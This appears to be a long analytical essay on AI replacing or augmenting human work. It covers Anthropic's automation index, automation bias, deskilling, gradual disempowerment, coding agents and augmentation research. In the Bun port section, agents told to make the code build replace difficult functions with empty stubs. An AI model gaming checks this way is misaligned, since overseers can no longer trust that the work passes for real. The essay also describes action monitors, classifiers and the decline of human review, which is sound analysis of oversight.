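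Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This corresponds to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. No measured area had reached AL5.

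According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to make the ratings. The jump may also overstate the change in practice, because a lot of work could have been just below the boundary between AL3 and AL4 in February. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's measurements of itself, concluding that the staff survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how the survey framed its questions.

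Where synergy is negative, cost adds to the pressure to reduce human roles, because the employer is paying a person who makes the result worse. But AI labour also costs money. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, overtook the company's monthly personnel costs, excluding stock-based pay, in April 2026.

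### Why tools tend to become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that AI systems that only advise people will lose out to ones that act. His economic argument is that people want results. A driver would rather arrive without driving than get excellent directions. And if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up everything else can at most double the system's speed.

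He also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem and which outside sources to consult. It can also do whatever a tool does, by giving an answer and taking no further action. So an agent should be at least as good as a tool at everything, and often better.

The comparison assumes that the agent acts only when its user would want it to. A hospital might reasonably prefer a weaker program that cannot email its patients. Current agents also get much of their ability from their base models, which learned without acting. Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing at once could slow or even stop the adoption of agents. He expects the pressure to adopt them to remain, and the products AI companies have released since then support his view.

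Augmentation tools can add to this pressure by recording how people steer models. The more real choices a tool leaves to its users, the more useful these records are for training models to replace them. If 1,000 researchers each made 200 choices a day among passages in a tool like Loom, the developer would collect 200,000 daily examples of a situation, the options and what an expert preferred. Kees and janus had warned against training models on such records.

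Anthropic has already used records of this kind to test its models. It found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions when the researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. But in 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A model that made every such choice would improve many of the bad ones but worsen many of the good ones, and nobody knows during a session which kind is next.

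### Losing the ability to check

People who are too slow to do the work might still supervise it, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why they are poorly suited to that job. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave operators with the rest, which are usually the hardest. Operators get less practice than before, but have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. In the meantime, they watch a system that rarely fails, and people are poor at staying alert while doing that.

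Automation bias gets worse as AI becomes more accurate. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes per case. If the AI is wrong once in ten cases, she finds a mistake about every 50 minutes. If it is wrong once in 1,000, she finds one about every 83 hours, and most people would start to skim long before then. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022) in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. Automation bias is thus partly learned, because reviewers find that checking seldom changes anything.

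Companies can have another AI do the checking. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw about 50 of them. This may catch far more than tired reviewers would, but people then depend on the monitors to find the cases that need their attention.

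Deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after relying on a machine, is a separate danger, because even an attentive person can't catch a mistake she no longer recognises. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Their clinics introduced AI that helps to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

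The study was not randomised, and critics have pointed out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas doctors find. The study also didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they look for growths. The number of adenomas found per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, though they probably would have if the doctors had become much less skilled. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious why doctors would come to depend on it.

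Research on language models is also inconclusive. In an experiment with 54 people, 83% of those who wrote an essay with a language model couldn't quote accurately from their essay afterwards, but a 2026 comment identified problems in the study's analysis and reporting. Calculators give some reason for optimism, since two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that they improved pupils' mathematical skills. Aviation seems closer to AI oversight, though, and pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill but get worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

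It is therefore too early to conclude that AI makes experts less skilled. A more predictable problem is that fewer people will become experts. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that juniors' share of new technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, although technical hiring as a whole grew. The study behind the article cautions that many of Anthropic's practices can't be copied across the economy, but somebody still has to train the people who will review work in 2040. Head Topics reports that a law firm in another Anthropic study found its junior lawyers were learning less because AI wrote the first drafts, so it had junior and senior lawyers correct those drafts together. This restores some of the practice but uses some of the time AI saved.

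### Gradual disempowerment

The same replacement could weaken people's influence over whole societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies, governments and cultural institutions serve people partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and creators.
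2. As AI becomes better and cheaper, each institution has good reasons to replace people, and those that refuse fall behind.
3. An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them. Strikes and resignations lose their force, and a state that taxes AI companies depends less on its citizens' wages.
4. The effects spread. Companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and AI-made culture can change what voters want.
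5. By the time people object, they may lack the power to reverse the process.

According to this argument, human roles can shrink even if no AI seizes power and no single replacement is a mistake. For example, a ministry that automates its tax office may give everyone better service.

Most people own little beyond their ability to work, and property and voting rights are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them. This weakens the argument that people will still own the companies and elect the governments, so AI that obeys owners and elected officials will serve human interests. The argument is a good one for people with large shareholdings.

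AI could also strengthen citizens. A cheap AI adviser that acts in a voter's interest could read every line of a budget and explain how it affects her. Such advisers could offset much of the loss if they do act in voters' interests, but governments and companies will also have advisers, and theirs will probably be better.

Others doubt that the process will be as smooth or quick as the argument requires. Danish records covering 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces showed no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours two years after their introduction, though these were early chatbots rather than agents that can do most of a job. Societies have also restricted profitable practices before, such as child labour. The argument makes a convincing case that the pressure exists, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to respond. It suggests they should respond while employers and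 governments still need them.

### What slows the change

Law is the most direct way to preserve human roles. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them and stop them. The Act also says overseers should be aware of automation bias. But an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In September 2026, California banned firing decisions made by AI alone.

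How much such laws achieve depends on what counts as human involvement. If a manager can comply by clicking "confirm" on a list of dismissals, the law adds only a few seconds and a nominal human approval. Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight expected of them, and that the policies can make flawed systems look legitimate. Anthropic similarly argues that requiring approval for every action of an agent causes friction without necessarily making it safer, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the trial in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands supports it.

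Laws could instead regulate how well the oversight works. Margondai and colleagues suggest planting known errors and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Requiring reviewers to catch, for example, 80% of planted errors would force employers to give them enough time, information and practice. This would preserve a real human role, but employers would resist the cost.

Liability can give companies a reason to keep human reviewers without anyone prescribing the details. Suppose an AI makes a costly mistake in 1% of cases, a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and her review costs $5 per case. A company that has to pay for the damage should employ her if a mistake costs more than $1,000 (5 / (0.01 × 0.5)). If the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, the threshold rises to $10,000. Liability therefore protects human review longest in fields such as surgery, where one mistake can be ruinous.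 It can also have a worse effect if a company keeps an employee mainly to have someone to blame. A Drexel University professor cited by Inc. Russia describes how such an employee gets used to checking less while the system works reliably for months, then has to step in and answer for the mistake when it fails.

Customers' preferences protect jobs in which a person's presence is part of what the customer is buying. Spectators still watch human chess players, and many patients will want to hear a serious diagnosis from a doctor. But the doctor could be reading out a machine's diagnosis. Customers seldom see who made the choices behind a product, so their preferences do more to preserve visible jobs than to keep humans in control of decisions.

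The most durable human role is in tasks where the goal exists only in someone's head. A couple who ask an AI to design their garden may realise only when they see a draft that they care more about shade than flowers. A more capable AI can't look up this preference, because the couple didn't have it until they saw the draft. They have to keep choosing as the work goes on, which is augmentation in the full sense, and this kind of judgment is less likely to decay through disuse than skill at checking the AI's work. The choices may take little of the total time, but by Amdahl's law they will limit the speed of the whole project once the AI is fast enough. To avoid this delay, a company could have the AI use customers' earlier choices to guess what they want. People are therefore most likely to keep this role when they are working for themselves and would have to live with a wrong guess.

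## Programming, from code completion to autonomous agents

Programmers have handed more of their work to AI than people in most other fields have, and researchers have measured the results unusually well. In about five years, programmers have gone from accepting suggested lines of code to supervising groups of agents.

### Who does what at each stage

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, previewed Copilot in 2021 and released it in June 2022. As a programmer typed, Copilot suggested how the line might continue, and she could accept the suggestion or keep typing. After ChatGPT appeared that November, programmers also described problems in a chat window and copied the answers into their programs.

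*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates the next two stages to 2025. Early that year, coding tools became agents that could edit several files, run tests and correct their own mistakes while the programmer watched. In May, GitHub introduced an agent that works without the programmer watching. The programmer assigns it a task, and it returns a pull request, a set of proposed changes that somebody can review before merging them into the main version of the program. By 2026, one person could supervise dozens of agents that reviewed each other's work.

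| Stage | Who writes | Who chooses the approach | Who checks | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line completion | The programmer, with AI finishing lines | The programmer | The programmer, who reads each suggestion | The programmer, line by line |
| Chat | AI, one passage at a time | Mostly the programmer | The programmer, who tries the code out | The programmer, when she copies it in |
| Agent she watches | AI, across many files | The programmer for the plan, AI for the details | AI runs tests and the programmer follows along | The programmer, for each step or in advance |
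| Agent working alone | AI | AI, within the task description | AI runs tests and a person may review the result | Usually a person, once per pull request |
| Group of agents | AI | The supervisor for the overall method, AI for the rest | Other agents and tests, with the supervisor sampling | The supervisor, possibly once for the whole project |

With line completion, the programmer easily passes the choice and stopping tests. From the third stage on, she passes them only if she follows what the agent is doing.

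### Trials of speed

Early experiments found large gains in speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports speed-ups of 21–56% in three randomised trials. The first Copilot experiment (Peng and colleagues, 2023) was at the top of that range. But these trials used isolated tasks, and much of a programmer's job is changing a large program without breaking it.

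In 2025, METR tested AI on that kind of work with sixteen experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI, and they took 19% longer on those tasks. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn’t moved* that the margin of error was wide, from 2% to 39%, and that the developers nevertheless believed AI had made them 20% faster. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, but the mistaken belief is a lasting reason to distrust surveys that ask programmers how much time AI saves them.

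METR's follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but neither result was statistically significant. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason.

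This probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would cut the time for four of them by 60% and make no difference to the rest, saving 24% of her time overall. If she withholds those four because she doesn't want to do them by hand, the trial finds no benefit. A trial like this can only measure tasks that people are still willing to do without AI, and there are fewer of those every year. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who joined, and it couldn't reliably measure time for people who ran several agents at once. It thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it can't say how much.

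### Output at one company

Company records don't have this problem, though nobody assigns the tools at random. He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Merged pull requests per engineer rose slightly more, by a factor of 2.3.

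AI doesn't explain the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracted the general trend, which they measured among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI and kept growing as she used it more, to about 46% by April 2026 in their main estimate. Some of that growth may reflect reverse causation, since developers who are getting more done also use AI more. The pull requests didn't get smaller, which they would have if developers had met the target by splitting up their work.

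The gain was 44% in projects started since 2022. In older projects it was only 12%, which was not statistically significant. This difference may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, did so badly with AI. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

### Why more code produces few extra products

A pull request is only part of a product. Demirer and colleagues used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out how much of the extra code reached users. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and estimated the combined effect of code completion, supervised agents and autonomous agents.

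| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

The 180% rise in coding activity that MIT Sloan, Demirer's business school, highlighted in September 2026 refers to commits. Releases rose by only 30%.

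Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with further work, such as reviewing changes or deciding what to release. If AI multiplies what arrives by A and the other work stays the same, the stage's output grows by a factor

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage's output depends on what arrives, and σ is how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human work. They estimate σ at 0.25, a low value that makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, twice as much code raises the stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much by 26%. Beyond that, more code adds almost nothing, much as Amdahl's law limits the speed of a project. The gain shrinks again at every later stage.

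The estimate of σ comes from fitting the model to the shrinking gains, so it describes the pattern but doesn't prove that human work causes it. Some of the extra code may simply be wordier, and some may not be worth releasing. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either the additional apps are worse or users haven't found them, and the data can't show which.

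### What happened to review

Review is one of the human stages that can delay a release. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

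People were not reviewing less in total. If the earlier percentages apply to early 2025, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39), while the number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32/11).

The company saw no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not revert a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. These checks would miss faults that take months to appear and working code that nobody at the company understands.

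Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted reviews in AI-related projects from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests reviewed by a second person was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests than for others. For people who ran fleets of agents, the reviewed share fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on code without detectable AI use.

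*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers experience these changes, found that those who used AI reviewers had no less trouble keeping up than those who didn't. It also describes StrongDM, a company that tells its agents that people must not review code. In Demirer and colleagues' model, AI output that needs review does not count until a person has reviewed it. Companies that merge unread code are betting that much of it no longer needs review.

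### How far programmers have withdrawn

AI companies often describe the change by the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic claims in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Both companies sell AI coding tools, and outsiders can't check either figure. Anthropic's figure is plausible, though, because He and colleagues found that their company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written by April 2026. In the open-source count, only 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI, though the count would have missed AI use that left none.

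These shares don't show who made the decisions. A programmer who dictates every detail to an agent and one who merges an agent's code without reading it could both report that AI wrote 100% of their code.

The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces an Anthropic study of Claude Code users. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Beginners interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in 9%. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect people learning to use the settings.

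The longest stretches of unsupervised work also grew between October 2025 and January 2026, with the longest 0.1% of turns going from less than 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes. The median turn remained at about 45 seconds, so most users still got responses from the agent often.

By mid-2026, many users had stopped approving each action individually. Anthropic reports that about half of active command-line users had written rules that approve certain commands automatically, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. In August, it began making an automatic check the default on most of its individual and team plans. A classifier now blocks actions it classifies as risky, and the agent goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users who want to approve each action now have to choose that setting, so future figures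 on automatic approval will be a weaker measure of how much users trust the agent.

### The Bun port

The case closest to full delegation is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig and suffered from recurring memory errors. Another language, Rust, detects many such errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, had Claude agents translate the program in 11 days that May. He used about 50 automated workflows, with as many as 64 agents running at once.

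1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide, which other agents reviewed and he read over.
2. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files.
3. Agents translated the rest. Two other agents reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. They saw the code but not the author's reasoning, and another agent applied their corrections.
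4. Agents worked through about 16,000 errors that prevented the program from being built, then through the failing tests.
5. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the result.

When something went wrong, he usually corrected the process instead of the code. At one point, he told agents to get the program to build, and they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He gave the reviewing agents a rule for rejecting such workarounds, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

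Sumner read a lot of the code, but he can't have read all of it. At ten lines a minute, the million lines the agents added would have taken about 1,700 hours to read, but 11 days have only 264. His approval therefore depended mainly on the tests and his checks that the reviewing agents were finding real mistakes.

The new version introduced 19 known faults, all of which Bun's team has fixed, and removed 128 old ones. One of the 19 arose when agents translated a safety check into its closest Rust equivalent. Rust omits that kind of check, and any code inside it, from the version that users get, and this check contained a step that the program needed. The code looked the same in both languages, and the developers' debugging version worked.

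Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used one of the company's models before its release, so he has reasons to present the project favourably. Willison (2026) found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude Code. This supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code already uses the new version, but not his estimate of the labour saved.

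Bun was also an unusually suitable project. The old program already defined what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both versions, and they made more than a million checks. A team building something new has no old version to compare it with.

### Whether programmers are still the agents

Sumner set the goal, decided to translate everything at once, and chose to keep the program's structure. The agents made nearly all the other decisions, though he could have stopped them at any time or discarded their work before anyone used it. This was an extreme version of the typical Claude Code session, in which the user makes most of the planning decisions and few of the execution decisions.

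Users' knowledge still seems to matter. In Anthropic's data, sessions with apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the subject. When a session ran into trouble, it still reached verified success 4% of the time for novices and 15% for experts. But models rated both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert. The data also don't show how well the agent would have done without a user.

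Much of a programmer's role is therefore now setting goals, but programmers have weaker control over which changes are accepted. Someone who merges a change without reading it makes a real choice only if something else would have alerted her to a bad change. Tests can do this when they express what people want. Bun's tests recorded years of decisions about how the program should behave, and Sumner relied on those decisions when he merged code he hadn't read. If agents write both the program and its tests, the same misunderstanding can get into both, and the program will pass the tests despite it.

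Few other kinds of work have checks this good. A programmer can run thousands of tests in minutes for little money, whereas a lawyer may not learn that a contract is badly worded until a dispute reaches court years later. Programmers can also restore the previous version of a file, and Sumner merged the new Bun about a month before Claude Code's users received it. A doctor can't take back a dose, but some programming mistakes are also irreversible, such as an agent leaking customers' data.

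Success with coding agents is therefore weak evidence that people in other jobs can safely delegate as much. The decline of human review may be a better guide to what will happen in those jobs, because it came from a growing volume of work and a shortage of people to read it. Any office that adopts agents could face the same pressure, and most would have no test suite to catch errors in the work their reviewers skip.

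## Developing augmentation tools ahead of autonomous agents

Programmers had AI that completed lines of code before they had agents that write whole programs, but that first stage lasted only a few years. Some economists and AI researchers want the equivalent stage in other kinds of work to last longer and achieve more. Their strategy is a form of differential development, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the general principle in 2002 that people should delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers. Applied to augmentation, this means building tools that strengthen people before building systems that replace them.

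If lawyers get a good tool for finding flaws in contracts before anyone sells an agent that writes and signs them, there will still be lawyers who can check the agent's contracts. If the agent comes first, law firms may have stopped training lawyers by the time somebody builds the tool.

### Reasons for changing the order

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI which imitates people tends to replace them. He calls this a trap because the people it replaces also lose the influence they would need to change course, as in the argument about gradual disempowerment. If AI lets people do new things instead, employers still need them, and they can claim a share of the gains. *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2023) similarly argues that companies can choose between replacing workers and extending what they can do, and that they currently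 lean too far towards automation.

Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, object to automating a job badly and hoping to improve the system later. A tool built to do the whole job works poorly with people when it can't do it alone. For example, an aircraft's autopilot flies the plane until something fails, then hands control to a startled, out-of-practice crew. A heads-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight, so if it fails during a landing, her hands are already on the controls. According to Autor and Manyika, airlines have had fewer tail strikes and burst tyres with these displays than with automatic landing, although the displays automate less.

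This argument applies only while full automation is out of reach. Autor and Manyika expected it to stay out of reach for most of the next decade, but that already looks doubtful for programming.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", which calls for faster progress on technologies that favour defence over attack and don't concentrate power. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on how AI could make people economically unnecessary, combines d/acc with augmentation. It recommends defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and using AI to rewrite insecure software, so that governments have less reason to restrict powerful tools to a few companies. Augmentation needs defences like these because it does little to stop people with harmful aims.

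Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, are mainly concerned with safety. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, they want developers to give up the goal of AI that improves itself and build AI that does research with people. In "co-improvement", people and AI choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together, and both become more capable. Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster than self-improvement, because people and AI are currently good at different things, and safer, because people can steer at every step. They report no experiments that test either claim.

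### Scoring the team

Developers put a lot of work into improving benchmark scores, and most benchmarks test the AI alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, which describes the project, summarises a model's results as

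Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the team's performance, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. Setting K to zero gives the person's score alone, and setting L to zero gives the AI's. The invented scores below compare two models with the same computing budget.

| | AI alone | With 10 minutes of human time | With 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 65 | 74 | 80 |
| Model B | 72 | 75 | 76 |

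An ordinary leaderboard would rank B first, but someone with 20 minutes to spend should choose A. A developer competing on the team score would therefore have a reason to build models like A. But an employer could also learn from the second row that B hardly needs a person.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, suggest a first benchmark based on real problems from open-source software. It would compare people working alone, an AI working alone, people working with an AI in real time, and people working with an AI that works separately and reports back. It would also measure participants' unaided skill before and after, which few benchmarks do and which could reveal deskilling.

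The main objection to testing human-AI teams is cost. If teams using one model solve 30% of problems and teams using another solve 35%, a study needs about 1,400 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A developer can't repeat that for every new version. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose cheap tests of the AI alone for basic abilities, tests with simulated users during development, and tests with real people for systems close to release.

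Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) have already built a team benchmark for programming, *CentaurEval*. Forty-five students and recent graduates each did two tasks alone and two with an AI. They solved 19% of the tasks alone and 31% with the AI, which solved 0.7% by itself. That is a synergy of about 12 percentage points, but the choice of tasks made synergy likely. Luo and colleagues accepted a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5% of the examples and other leading models at most 10%. The result shows that people can get useful work from an AI that fails alone, but it doesn't show how often such tasks occur. The models date from mid-2025, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that better ones may no longer need the person.

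### Training a model to collaborate

Developers usually reward a model for its next reply, which encourages it to answer immediately even when the request is unclear. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead rewarded replies for how well the rest of the conversation went:

1. The model writes a possible reply.
2. Another language model, playing a user with a hidden goal, continues the conversation for a few turns.
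3. A program scores the whole conversation. It adds points for reaching the goal and for engaging the user, and subtracts points for length.
4. The average score over several simulated continuations becomes the reward for the original reply.

In one example, a user wanted code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumed she also wanted to remove common words such as "the", and its final version was still wrong after she corrected it. The trained model asked about her preferences first and then wrote correct code.

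Wu and colleagues further trained a small version of Llama 3.1 and compared the result with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions.

| Task with a simulated user | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (overlap with a target text, out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming (% of tests passed) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics (% correct) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

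The paper's headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is the average relative improvement over the prompted model. The absolute gains were two to four points, and the trained model still failed most of the programming and mathematics tasks.

In a user study, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people spent 10.4% less time. People rated their own documents. Nobody wrote without an AI, so the study can't show a gain over people writing alone.

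Training also made the model ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also answered only 72% of the clear ones directly, down from 90%. Under Horvitz's rule, those unnecessary requests for clarification would count against the model.

The choice of simulated user matters when training an assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. When an ordinary language model had played the user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the simulator had learned from real users' messages, they preferred it 58% of the time. Users played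 by an ordinary language model tend to be too cooperative and too clear, so an assistant gets little practice with confused or impatient people.

Wu and colleagues used a language model to play the user, but still found benefits for real users. They had told the model to imitate typical user behaviour, and their assistant, tasks and scoring differed from those in the later study, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. But the later study gives a good reason to distrust gains that appear only in simulation. Both studies also relied on users' opinions, and in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude, users often gave good ratings to conversations in which they risked giving up their own judgment. A company that wants to train for augmentation would also have to reward something else, such as whether the person can explain the result or do better unaided next time.

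### Funding, procurement, tax and liability

Governments could pay for work that companies have little reason to do, such as long trials with real users, shared test platforms and new interfaces that competitors could copy. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommend more public funding for technology that complements people.

Public procurement could create demand for augmentation tools. Governments pay for much of education and healthcare, and Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want officials with AI expertise to advise on which tools suit these services. A health service could require suppliers to test a diagnostic tool with its own doctors and report three results: the team's gain over doctors alone, its gain over the better of doctors alone or AI alone (synergy), and the doctors' unaided accuracy six months later. This would favour companies that had designed their tools for human-AI teams. The policy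 would be harder to justify if the tests showed that the AI did better alone than with doctors.

The same economists want to tax labour and machines equally, because American employers pay more tax on wages than on equipment and software. Suppose a person does a job for $50 and a machine does it for $55. With a 25% tax on wages and 5% on machines, the person costs $62.50 and the machine $57.75, so the employer chooses the machine even though it costs more before tax. With a 15% tax on both, the person costs $57.50 and the machine $63.25, so the employer keeps the person. But if the machine's price falls to $5, the employer will choose it even with equal taxes.

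Liability would act more directly on developers. Aguirre proposes strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, meaning that a company would pay for harm even if it wasn't careless. Narrower or less autonomous systems would face lighter rules. An agent's price would then include some of the damage it might do, which would make tools that wait for a person more competitive. The law would have to define autonomy by what a person actually controls, or companies could escape strict liability by adding an approval button.

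### Who is building these tools

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, is the best-known company to have started with collaboration as a stated aim. When it launched in February 2025, it promised to build systems that work with people instead of focusing solely on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, released that October, lets researchers train open models for their own purposes. This may make them more capable, but they can use Tinker to train autonomous agents just as easily.

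Academic groups have released more specific work, though on a small scale. Luo and colleagues published 450 programming tasks and the software for testing models on them, and Suh and colleagues published their code, assistants and simulated users. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has explained how centaur evaluations should work but says its own are still in preparation. Weston and Foerster published a research agenda. So far, the strategy has produced more proposals and prototypes than products that people use every day.

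### Whether the two kinds of tool need different abilities

Differential development is possible only if developers can improve augmentation without improving autonomous agents as much. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that they can. In the study, models did seven work tasks themselves and also wrote advice for a weaker model doing the same tasks. The model that did a task best gave the best advice on only two of the seven. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with any model's advice, and only one model's advice helped on average. However, the weaker model stood in for a human worker, and people may ignore bad advice more easily or may need a different kind of advice.

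On a benchmark built from real conversations, Suh and colleagues' best training method helped most with open-ended work such as creative writing, but made no significant difference to mathematics or programming. The method seems to have improved how the assistant dealt with users without making it much better at solving problems alone, which suggests that these are separate skills.

However, general progress in AI helps people too. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes experiments in which professionals worked with models trained using different amounts of computing power. It attributes about 56% of the reduction in their working time to increased computing power and the rest to better algorithms and other changes, including what users had learned. More computing power also produces better agents. Weston and Foerster's research partner would need to design experiments and analyse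 errors, as an automated researcher would, so it has the same dual-use problem as other tools for alignment research.

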